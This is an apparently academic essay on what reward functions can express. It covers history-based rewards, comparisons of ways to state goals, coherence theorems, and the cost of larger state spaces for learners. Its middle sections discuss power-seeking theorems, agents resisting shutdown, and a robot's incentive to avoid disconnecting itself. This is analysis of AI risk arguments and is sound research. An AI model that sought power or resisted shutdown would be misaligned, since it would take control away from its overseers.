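With several objectives, it matters whether Alice combines the scores within each run or first averages each score over all runs. Suppose the coffee robot can serve only one of two floors in a run, and the floor it serves gets 1 point. If it chooses the floor by coin toss, each floor averages half a point. Alice might judge policies by the floor with the lower average. The coin-tossing robot then scores 0.5, while a robot that always serves the same floor scores 0. This preference ranks a mixture of two policies above both of them, so adding history to the state doesn't make it expressible. Alice might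 instead take the smaller of the two floors' scores in each run and average that over runs, in which case all these robots score 0. If a run is long enough to serve both floors, a history-based reward can express this second preference by giving the smaller of the two floors' totals at the end of the run.

Skalse and Abate's definitions combine averages, so their results on worst scores, thresholds and strict priorities survive the extension, apart from special cases.

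Risk aversion has two forms as well. If Alice values each extra unit of return less than the one before, she can let $U$ be the square root of the return. A guaranteed return of 5 then scores about 2.24, while an even chance of 11 or 0 scores about 1.66, so she prefers the safe option. A Markov reward can express this preference once the state includes a running total of the return so far. Adding history to the state doesn't make a penalty on variance expressible, because variance depends on all the trajectories a policy might produce, and the history records only one.

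Modal tasks concern what the agent could have done, which the history usually doesn't record. Suppose a robot must always be able to return to its starting point. It walks into a room, the door closes behind it, and it stays there. In one building the door opens from the inside, and in another it doesn't. The trajectory is the same in both buildings, so any score based on trajectories is the same too, even though the robot has broken the rule only in the second. The history would distinguish the two buildings if the robot had tried the door or if the lock were visible.

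### Runs that never end

The construction rewards the agent on the final step, which an endless run doesn't have. Suppose Alice wants the robot to keep delivering coffee forever, however long the gaps between deliveries. We can't tell from any finite history whether the robot succeeds, because it might stop for good after a thousand deliveries or start again after a long idle period.

Bounded discounted rewards can't express this goal, even if they depend on the full history. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the hundredth step adds less than 0.0003 to the return. Two trajectories that agree for the first hundred steps therefore have almost the same return, even if only one meets the goal.

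Something similar happens when the goal is to deliver a cup eventually. The probability of success jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the robot's chance of delivering at each step rises above zero. A robot with a chance of 0.001 per step will eventually succeed with probability 1, but a discounted reward of 1 for the first delivery gives it a value of only about 0.01. Subramani and colleagues use jumps of this kind to show that discounted rewards with a finite memory cannot express some goals that a logical formula can.

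Bowling and colleagues deal with endless runs by comparing policies over longer and longer finite stretches. One policy is at least as good as another if it does at least as well over every stretch beyond some length. As Abel and Ho point out, this allows the comparison to go back and forth for a long time before it settles. It may also never settle. If one robot delivers coffee on steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another on steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on, they take turns being one cup ahead forever. Judged by the number of cups, neither policy is at least as good as the other.

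### Seventeen ways to state a goal

History-based rewards can't express everything, but other ways of stating goals might express more. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating goals. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each method paired with itself.

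Five of the methods each express some ranking that none of the other four can. The examples below show one strength and one limit of each. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and sets the reward, so it keeps a small memory of the history.

| Way of stating the goal | Can express | Can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine, with discounting | Prefer policies that will try all three actions at some point | Reach the target eventually, no matter when |
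| Formula in temporal logic, true or false of each trajectory | Reach the target eventually, no matter when | A strict order of three policies that each produce one fixed trajectory |
| Long-run average reward | Ignore a choice made once, but care about it if it recurs forever | Any preference about the beginning of a run alone |
| Function of the average discounted return | Reach a probability of 50%, with no credit for more | Prefer policies that will try all three actions at some point |
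| Reward plus a term for the policy's action probabilities | Prefer policies that don't choose at random | Ignore a choice made once, but care about it if it recurs forever |

A score on whole trajectories can express everything that a reward machine or a temporal-logic formula can. Methods that rank probability distributions over trajectories are more expressive. A ranking of all policies is the most expressive of these, and can include preferences about states the agent never visits.

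Some of this expressive power depends on unrealistic assumptions. Subramani and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express any score on trajectories if one may apply an arbitrary function to the return. They choose rewards that give every trajectory a different return. With two actions worth 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.1, the actions 1, 0, 1, 1 give a return of 1.011, so the digits record the whole history. A function of the return can then assign any score to each history. But standard computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the record is incomplete after about 16 steps. Another of their proofs allows a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, or 1,600 reward functions for an environment with 20 states and 4 actions.

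Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 methods is both dominant in expressivity and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressivity, but only suspect that the most expressive methods are intractable in general. They consider only policies that choose actions based on the current state, and warn that results could differ for policies with memory.

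How easy a reward is to optimise may matter more than what it can express to someone who has to train an agent. Abel and Ho note that much of the history of rewards has had far less to do with what they can express than with what they make it possible to compute.

### Must a reasonable preference satisfy the axioms?

If every reasonable preference over gambles satisfies the four axioms, the limits on average scores exclude only unreasonable goals, so they are harmless. Subramani and colleagues themselves wonder how much anyone gains from methods more expressive than a score on trajectories, if we should judge policies by the trajectories they might produce and our preferences should satisfy independence and continuity.

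The best argument for independence is that an agent whose preferences violate it can have reason to abandon its own plan partway through. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the office opens, and Alice wants her robot to make as many deliveries as possible with no more than one spill a day on average. On an open day, a fast policy results in ten deliveries and two spills, and a careful policy results in six deliveries and one spill. Before the toss, the fast policy is better, because closed days bring its average down to one spill. But once the office has opened, the fast policy can be expected to cause two spills that day, so under the same rule the robot should switch to the careful policy, even though its plan already accounted for the office opening.

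Bowling and colleagues object to goals with limits on averages for this reason. They propose the principle of sequential consistency: if one continuation is better than another after a certain history, it should also be better when planning in advance for that history. Independence implies this principle, but they think the principle is much harder to reject than independence. People do violate it. For example, someone may prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but take the \$100 when the hundredth day comes. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of people who pursue it, so human inconsistency doesn't show that the goals are inconsistent.

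Alice could avoid the reversal by applying the spill limit once, before the toss, and then holding the robot to the plan. But the robot would then have to keep taking closed days into account even on days when the office is open.

The argument has less force against Alice's refusal to accept any risk of injury. If one branch of a plan carries an unavoidable risk, she stops caring whether the coffee is late on another branch. This also violates sequential consistency, but she becomes indifferent rather than changing her mind. The robot can still choose on-time coffee on the safe branch without going against its plan. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that goals like this, which no reward function expresses, can still have optimal policies, and that these policies satisfy step-by-step equations much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning. So the lack of a reward function doesn't show that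 a goal is incoherent or impossible to pursue.

One can also assume consistency over time directly, as *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does with an axiom that a person always agrees with their future self once the next state is known. The paper then builds up values step by step, with separate rules for time and risk that can both depend on the history.

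Completeness is also doubtful because some virtues, such as justice and mercy, may be impossible to compare. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on this point. Being unable to compare two things is different from being indifferent between them. But a designer who has to give each trajectory one number implies a comparison anyway, and the agent will act on it even though nobody judged it to be right.

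Fairness is perhaps the hardest case for independence. Suppose the robot has one cup left, and two colleagues, Ann and Ben, both want it. Alice doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather have the robot toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. Independence rules out this preference, because the coin toss leads to one of two outcomes that she considers equally good. A defender of the axioms can reply that Alice has described the outcomes badly, because "Ann got the cup after a fair toss" is different from "Ann got the cup because the robot always chooses her". If the history records the toss, $U$ can score the fair procedure higher, and Alice satisfies the axioms again.

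This reply works for nearly any apparent violation if the history includes enough. For example, if it recorded the probability with which the robot chose each action, $U$ could reward unpredictability. But the more we allow the history to contain, the fewer preferences the axioms exclude, and the less we learn about a preference by finding that it satisfies them.

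## If almost any behaviour maximises some reward, what does that predict?

The more a reward function can depend on, the easier it is to find one that fits a given behaviour. At the extreme, the reward can simply copy the behaviour. Take any deterministic policy $\pi$, which may depend on the full history $h$, and give a reward of 1 when the agent does what $\pi$ would do and 0 when it does anything else:

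$$r(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is an indicator reward. An agent that follows $\pi$ earns the largest possible reward at every step, so $\pi$ is optimal.

### A robot that only twitches

Suppose a robot lies on the office floor and works through a long list of movements stored in its memory (left arm, left arm, right leg, and so on). Under the indicator reward for that list, this robot behaves perfectly, and one that gets up to fetch coffee does worse.

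If a random number generator drives the twitches instead, that policy is still optimal under a reward of 0 for everything, but so is every other policy. After the twitching ends, we can always write a reward function that gives reward only for the exact movements that happened.

The construction needs a small change if the agent can affect how long a run lasts. Suppose $\pi$ twitches twice and switches the robot off at the third step, but would go on twitching if the robot were still on. With a discount factor of 0.9, following $\pi$ earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that stays on loses the 0.81 but then earns rewards forever by twitching, which brings its total to 9.19. The version that Alice used earlier to express a single policy, with 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, avoids this problem.

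The claim that a robot maximises some reward rules out no behaviour unless we restrict the class of reward functions. Suppose we have watched a robot twitch a thousand times and want to predict its next movement. For every movement it could make, there is a reward function that fits all the twitches so far and makes that movement optimal.

Even a simple restriction on the reward can be enough to make a prediction. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that can stay in either of two states or move between them, with rewards that depend only on the state. No such reward makes it uniquely optimal to alternate forever, because if one state has a higher reward, the agent should go there and stay. If we know that the rewards differ, we can therefore predict that an optimal agent won't keep alternating, but we can't predict this if the reward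 may also depend on the previous action.

### Coherence theorems and goals

This problem is important in an argument about whether advanced AI systems will have goals. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* sets out the argument before rejecting it:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
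3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Utility is a score on outcomes, like Alice's $U$ on trajectories, and expected utility is its average. People who make this argument often add that such agents will probably seem goal-directed, acquire power and resources, and resist being shut down.

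The usual illustration of a dominated strategy is a money pump. Suppose Alice prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink she prefers. She starts with coffee, pays to swap it for juice, pays to swap the juice for tea, and pays to swap the tea for coffee, so she ends up with the drink she started with and three fewer pennies.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence theorems do not entail goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function isn't enough to make behaviour goal-directed. The indicator reward supports the first premise, and the twitching robot illustrates the second. Shah relies on an intuitive sense of "goal-directed".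 Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes him to mean things like behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources.

The money pump doesn't refute Shah, because Alice may have wanted that exact sequence of swaps. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited anyone. If utility can depend on the whole history, no sequence of choices is inconsistent by itself. In a world without chance, the axioms of independence and continuity don't constrain behaviour, since they concern gambles. We can satisfy the other two axioms, completeness and transitivity, by ranking the history that happened above all the rest.

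Shah concludes only that an argument for advanced systems having goals needs a further premise, not that such systems will lack goals. The *Comment* accepts that his argument is technically sound, but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

*There are no coherence theorems* denies the first step instead. One reason to doubt it is that an agent can avoid sure losses without having a utility for everything. If Alice can't rank a painting against a violin, she might swap the painting for the violin, and then the violin for the same painting, now scratched, which would leave her worse off for certain. But she can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse. No utility function represents her preferences, because she prefers the painting to the scratched painting but can't rank the violin against either.

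### Are simple rewards more informative?

A natural reply to Shah is that nobody expects a system to have a reward function that rewards one particular list of twitches. With four possible movements, a random list of 1,000 twitches takes about 2,000 bits to specify, or two bits per twitch. "Reward coffee on the desk" is far shorter if the state includes the coffee's location.

If we assume that the reward is simple, we can make predictions. When somebody leaves a chair in the corridor, a robot that maximises a reward for coffee on the desk should go round it, while a robot that maximises a reward for a fixed list of movements should walk into it.

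But some very short reward functions produce no goal-directed behaviour either. "Give 1 for choosing the option labelled A" has an optimal policy that always takes option A, whatever happens next. "Give 0 for everything" is even shorter. So an assumption of simplicity excludes most lists of twitches, but not everything that Shah had in mind.

The assumption is also not part of the coherence theorems, which allow utilities of any complexity. Anyone who uses this reply needs a reason to think that designers will write simple reward functions, or that training will favour systems that act on simple ones.

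Simplicity is even less helpful when we try to work out what somebody wants from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. We see only the resulting policy, $p(R) = \pi$.

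For example, Ben can have coffee or tea every morning, and he always takes coffee. At least two explanations fit:

- Coffee has a reward of 1 and tea has a reward of 0, and Ben's planner chooses the action with the highest reward.
- Coffee has a reward of −1 and tea has a reward of 0, and Ben's planner chooses the action with the lowest reward.

Both pairs predict the same behaviour every morning, but a robot designed to help Ben would bring him coffee if it used the first pair and tea if it used the second. The reward in the first pair is the indicator reward for Ben's policy. A third pair gives every drink a reward of 0 and has a planner that chooses coffee regardless of the reward.

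Planners of that last kind are enough to prove the general result. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function, because the planner can ignore its input. Watching Ben for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows his whole policy. The ignorance can be costly as well. Using a result from Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. (Regret is the value lost by not following the best policy.)

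It may seem obvious that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits Ben's behaviour determines his policy, and computing $p(R)$ takes only a short extra program. So $K(\pi)$ can't be much larger than $K(p,R)$.
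2. Given the policy, another short program produces a degenerate pair, such as a reward of 0 and a planner that always outputs $\pi$.
3. So the degenerate pair is almost as simple as any pair that fits.

In symbols, with $c$ standing for the length of those short programs,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c.$$

The explanation we would find reasonable usually needs more information than the simplest one. If Ben means to go to bed at eleven but looks at his phone until one, most people would say that he wants to sleep and gives in to temptation. That explanation has to describe his behaviour and identify which part of it is a mistake, so it is more complex than saying that he wants to look at his phone until one.

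Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few extra bits. So even if we excluded the degenerate pairs, a pair with the opposite reward would be about as simple as the intended one.

The argument is only partly formal, because complexity depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the code for the intended pair could be the single character "0", while every other pair could need a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

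When the planner and the reward are both unknown, preferring simple pairs is therefore close to preferring simple descriptions of behaviour. An observer with this preference might predict what Ben will do but won't identify what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone can't supply. They point out that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share some of these assumptions.

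### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

The money pump is a real problem for Alice if utility can depend on what happens in the world but not on the agent's actions. If she cares only about her final drink and her final amount of money, she has paid three pennies for nothing.

Turner and colleagues use a restriction of this kind to study whether optimal agents seek power. Their reward functions depend only on the state. They define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

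$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns a discounted sum into an average per step.

Suppose each state has an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot locked in a cupboard has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A robot that can settle permanently in either of two rooms has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. If the robot can settle in the first room but has to leave the second after every visit, it can spend at most half its time in the second room. With a discount factor of 0.9, its POWER is about 0.59.

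These numbers depend on the distribution. If we know that only the cupboard has a reward, the cupboard has the highest POWER. To explain the sense in which most reward functions favour the rooms, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with the versions we get by moving its rewards between states. If a reward function makes the cupboard best, we can swap the cupboard's reward with either room's, and each of the two swaps produces a reward function that favours a room.

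"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries. In these environments, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward tends to move towards larger sets of possible final states.

Whether this tendency exists depends on what the utility function can take as input. Suppose a robot first chooses whether to disconnect its wheels and camera. Its program then issues ten commands, each "left" or "right". If the robot is still connected, each command takes it to the room on that side, and it sees where it is. If it has disconnected itself, it stays where it is and sees nothing, whatever the commands are.

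If each possible outcome gets an independent random utility from the same continuous distribution, the side with more distinct outcomes is more likely to include the best one.

| Utility depends on | Distinct outcomes if disconnected | Distinct outcomes if connected | Chance that staying connected is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Everything the robot sees | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
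| Everything it sees and does | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

If utility can depend on the history of observations, the tendency to stay connected becomes much stronger, because there are many more things to see with a working camera. If the history also includes actions, the tendency disappears. Ten "left" commands sent to dead wheels then count as a different outcome from nine "lefts" and a "right", and either may have the highest utility, so the best policy for a random utility of this kind generally looks like twitching.

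The last two cases can differ by only a small change in the environment. If the robot had a screen that displayed every command even after it disconnected the camera, its observations would include its actions, and the chance in the second row would also be 50%.

The percentages come from assigning utilities at random, which neither designers nor training methods do, so they are not forecasts about real systems. A system that can represent preferences about its actions may still end up with a reward that depends only on the final state. To predict what it will do, we need to know which kind of reward it is likely to have, which depends on how people build and train it.

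Turner and colleagues also prove their results for optimal policies, and leave learned policies to future work. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon pose an existential risk. He summarises the idea behind them roughly as follows: many kinds of agents will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. Whether power is useful depends on the environment and the goals. To conclude that a system will pursue power, we also have to assume that it recognises the opportunity and acts on it.

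### Is there pressure towards such rewards?

Grace has two objections to using Shah's argument to dismiss coherence. The first is that a consideration can make behaviours more or less likely without ruling any out. The second is that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it.

She illustrates the second point with an assistant that buys a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays \$6 for a membership whose morning classes it can't use. If the assistant is trying to get its owner a good membership and save money, but weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change. That holds even though an observer could say that the assistant enjoys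 agreeing to things.

Grace describes three ways incoherence might disappear. The agent might notice the problem and correct itself, its makers might correct it or select a more coherent system, or it might lose to coherent agents in competition. She expects these changes to be small. An agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue ones will probably settle on something like twelve, rather than come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue its existing aims more effectively.

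This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Shah has shown coherence to be irrelevant. But each of the three routes adds a premise about how agents change or which agents survive. The argument also relies on agents starting with preferences about fairly ordinary things, such as money or clicks. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is already coherent, so it has no internal reason to change, although its owner might object to how much money the preference costs.

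Grace is cautious about the size of the effect. She notes that humans remain incoherent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years, and that coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

An agent can care a great deal about results without having grasping goals, meaning goals that always give it a reason to acquire more resources, with no limit on how it gets them. Suppose a program, A, trades shares to maximise profit. We can define a utility function that assigns 1 to copying A when A's choice is legal and to making no trade when it isn't, and 0 to anything else. The resulting trader maximises expected utility and gives up profit only where A would break the law.

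An agent's goal can also be limited to a small part of the world. A chess program that chooses among legal moves can play far better than any human without evaluating the option of seizing more computers. Both programs are consistent with decision theory.

The best way to answer is to accept all this and look at how people will produce capable systems. Training can reward only what somebody can assess, and results are often easier to assess than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. If most feedback is about profit, training may produce something closer to A than to the law-abiding trader. Competition could strengthen this effect, because a firm that respects fewer limits may make more money.

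This answer makes grasping goals plausible, but it depends on the costs of training and supervision, which can change. A developer could first train A and then train a second program to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. That would take two training runs instead of one, and somebody would still have to recognise an illegal trade. It would also help little if A could do serious harm before the second program was ready.

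## What does a larger state space cost the learner?

Once the state includes everything that has happened, a reward function can express far more of what Alice wants, but the robot has far more states to learn about. Suppose the coffee robot has 4 actions and 20 states, which include whether someone is asking for coffee at that moment. Each step then has 20 × 4 = 80 combinations of state and action, so a ten-step run has up to 80¹⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁹. A simulator that ran a billion of them per second would take about 340 years to go through them all. (If the robot always starts in the same state and its actions never misfire, the number drops to 4¹⁰, or about a million.)

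But the only fact about the past that affects Alice's reward is whether a request is still outstanding. One bit of memory can record that, as the lamp on the desk does. With that bit, there are 40 states, and every history earns the same reward as before.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state, so more states mean more entries to learn. Each entry estimates the return that will follow, and the robot adjusts it whenever it tries that action in that state. If the states are histories, the entries it adjusts on Monday apply only to Monday's exact sequence of events. If a wheel slips at the second step on Tuesday, every later state in that run is new, and the table contains only initial guesses for it. The robot could deliver coffee a thousand times and still have no learned estimates to guide it after an unfamiliar slip. With the memory bit,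 all histories that end in the same state with the same bit share their entries, so there are only 160 to learn.

### Keeping only the history that matters

Alice could work out by hand what the robot has to remember, but Bacchus and colleagues give an algorithm that derives it from a description of the reward. They write the description in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Let $G$ mean that the robot delivers coffee and $C$ that someone asks for it. Alice's rule is then

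$$G \wedge \ominus(\neg G \;\mathsf{S}\; C),$$

where $\ominus$ means "at the previous step" and $\neg G \;\mathsf{S}\; C$ means "there has been no delivery since the last request".

The algorithm works backwards from the reward. To know whether a delivery now deserves a reward, the robot must know whether $\neg G \;\mathsf{S}\; C$ was true one step ago. That formula is true at any step if someone is asking at that step, or if there is no delivery at that step and the formula was true at the step before. The robot can therefore update the formula's truth value from the current state and its previous value, so a single yes-or-no label, the memory bit, is enough.

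Bacchus and colleagues prove that the extended states produced in this way give every history its original reward, so the best policy for the extended problem is also best for the original one. How many states this takes depends on the rule:

| Alice rewards | What the robot must remember | States |
|---|---|---|
| The first delivery after each request | Whether a request is outstanding | 40 |
| Any delivery within ten steps of a request | How many of the ten steps are left | 220 |
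| Any delivery exactly ten steps after a request | Which of the last ten steps had a request | 20,480 |

The third rule requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labels for each original state, though it sounds no more complicated than the second. The robot needs this many because requests can overlap and each one sets its own time for a rewarded delivery. In general, formulas with a total length of $L$ can multiply the number of states by up to $2^L$.

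For richer logics, building the memory can itself be infeasible. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* that one standard translation from temporal logic to an automaton has worst-case complexity doubly exponential in the number of basic events. (For example, $2^{2^n}$ exceeds four billion when $n$ is 5.) Some rules have no finite automaton. If Alice wants one cup for every request, however many requests pile up, the robot needs a counter with no upper limit.

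A reward machine is another way to write down a small memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines one as a set of nodes, a starting node, a rule that gives the next node from the current node and the latest event, and a rule that gives the reward. A separate labelling function maps each world state to an event. The coffee task needs two nodes, "idle" and "waiting". A request moves the machine from idle to waiting. A delivery then moves it back and gives a reward of 1, while a delivery in the idle node gives no reward. The learner treats each pair of world state and node as one state, so there are again 20 × 2 = 40 states.

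The memory can also be a number. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is worth 3.0. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.2. The next day, however, the agent is in the same state, so the same calculation leads it to play again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.0.

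The solution is to multiply the weight of each objective by its own discount factor every day. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.68, and starting work is worth 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, so the agent keeps to its plan. Pitis proves that a Markov reward generally cannot combine objectives with different discount factors if the combined preference has to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, stay consistent over time, and be indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective. Adding the current weight of each objective to the state removes this obstacle.

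One extra number can be a large addition for a learner that uses a table. In this example the weights take new values every day, so the agent never returns to exactly the same state and has to learn that day 40 is much like day 41.

### When the robot has to learn what to remember

All these methods assume that somebody can describe the reward. Suppose instead that the robot only notices that some deliveries earn a reward and others don't. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that if the robot assumes a Markov reward, it may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make.

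They combine reinforcement learning with algorithms that learn automata:

1. The robot explores, and records each run and whether it earned the reward.
2. An algorithm looks for a small automaton that accepts the sequences that earned the reward and rejects the others.
3. The robot adds the automaton's current node to its state, replays its recorded runs to update its estimates, and goes on exploring.

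They try two algorithms for the second step. L\* tests whether particular sequences earn a reward. The number of tests it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, but the robot has to carry out each sequence to get the answer. In one of their environments, a move goes in the intended direction 60% of the time, so a sequence of ten moves goes to plan only about 6 times in 1,000. The other algorithm, EDSM, works from the recorded runs. It starts with a tree that contains all of them and merges nodes that appear equivalent. If no recorded run distinguishes two nodes, EDSM may merge them by mistake.

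Gaon and Brafman prove that the version with L\* eventually reaches the best policy with probability 1 if the robot keeps trying every action and the underlying learning method would reach the best policy given the right states. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes. A good limit would be hard to find for learning from recorded runs alone, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can reliably learn automata from random examples.

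In the experiments, a robot on a 5×5 grid could clean stains and pick up fruit. When the robot earned the reward for fruit only after cleaning all the stains, it found the best policy in about 2 million steps if it had the correct automaton from the start. With EDSM it came close after about 8 million steps, and with L\* it had made little progress after 25 million. When it earned the reward for fruit only after two moves to the right, L\* succeeded in about 10 million steps, against about 6 million with the correct automaton, and EDSM got stuck on a worse policy. Neither algorithm worked on both rewards, and where one did work, training took about two to four times as many steps as with the correct automaton.

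Exploration is part of the difficulty. A robot that has found one rewarded sequence tends to repeat it, but to learn the rule it also needs to know what happens after other sequences.

Shehab and colleagues try to recover the memory from an expert's behaviour, without seeing any rewards or knowing which events matter. If the expert in a given cell usually turns left after one history and right after another, the two histories must have left the expert's reward machine in different nodes. Each such pair is a constraint, and a solver searches for machines that satisfy all of them.

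In one experiment, the expert patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 4×4 grid. A machine with four nodes can represent this task, so an agent that knows the machine has only 16 × 4 = 64 states to handle. But going through all histories of up to nine steps produced 382,000 trajectories and 414 million pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues then chose pairs on which the remaining candidate machines disagreed, so that each answer could rule out about half of them. This method needed only about 10,300 trajectories and 292,000 pairs, and it recovered the right machine in 29 of 30 trials.

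Choosing informative examples helps, but the method assumes access to the exact probabilities of the expert's actions after any history. A robot that only watched an expert would have to estimate them, and it couldn't tell when to stop. The general guarantee covers histories of up to $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of world states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of nodes the machine could have. For the patrol, that is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, although nine were enough.

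### Goals that no fixed amount of practice can guarantee

Even a robot with the right memory is not always guaranteed to learn a goal. Suppose a coffee machine has two unmarked buttons, and each press has a small chance $p$ of having any effect. When a press does have an effect, the good button produces a cup and the bad button permanently breaks the machine. Alice wants the robot to get a cup eventually. It will succeed with probability 1 if it always presses the good button, and never if it always presses the bad one.

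If $p$ is one in a million, a robot that practises for 1,000 presses has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing happen, and then it can only guess. More practice would help with this machine. But Alice doesn't know $p$, and for any number of presses she allows, there is a $p$ so small that the robot will probably learn nothing. So no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for this goal after a fixed number of steps in every environment. The same argument applies to "never break the machine" and "keep delivering coffee forever".

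Adding a deadline makes the goal learnable. If the cup must arrive within ten presses and $p$ is one in a million, even the good button succeeds only about once in 100,000 attempts, so choosing the bad one barely lowers the chance of success. If $p$ is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot will soon learn from practice which button is better. In general, if a fixed number of steps always determines whether the robot has met a goal, and the robot can start again after each run, we can calculate in advance how many runs are enough. Temporal-logic goals with such a time limit are therefore learnable with a guarantee in any finite environment, while goals like "eventually" and "never" are not.

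Alice can get a guarantee for "eventually" if she knows something about the environment. For example, if she knows that $p$ is at least one in a thousand, pressing each button 5,000 times will almost certainly be enough. Discounting also restores the guarantee, because presses in the distant future hardly count, but it changes the goal to one that favours early cups.

### Does the same problem affect neural networks?

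A neural network tends to produce similar outputs for similar histories rather than keeping a separate entry for each one, so experience with one history can carry over to others. But the network still has to learn which differences between histories matter.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, first test this on a combination lock. The lock has ten positions in a row and two actions. The correct action moves the agent one position forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it opens the lock. One small network received the current position, and another received the list of all actions so far. The first network learned the combination and converged within 30,000 steps. The second had not opened the lock after 800,000.

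The number of histories can't fully explain this failure. There are only 1,024 sequences of ten actions, so an agent that tried each one from the start would open the lock within about 10,000 steps. The first network also gets more feedback, because its input shows when it has gone back to the start, which means its last action was wrong. The second network's input contains only its own actions, and it receives the same penalty whether an action is right or wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a compact state from the benefit of extra feedback.

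Yuan and Xie then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on three kinds of puzzle. In Sudoku and Futoshiki the player fills a grid with numbers, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model first learned from a few thousand solved examples, and then from a reward of 1 for each puzzle it solved and 0 for each failure. One version saw the starting board and its moves so far, and another saw only the current board. A third, the control, saw the current board and all earlier boards and moves.

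| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves so far | 92.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Current board, earlier boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |

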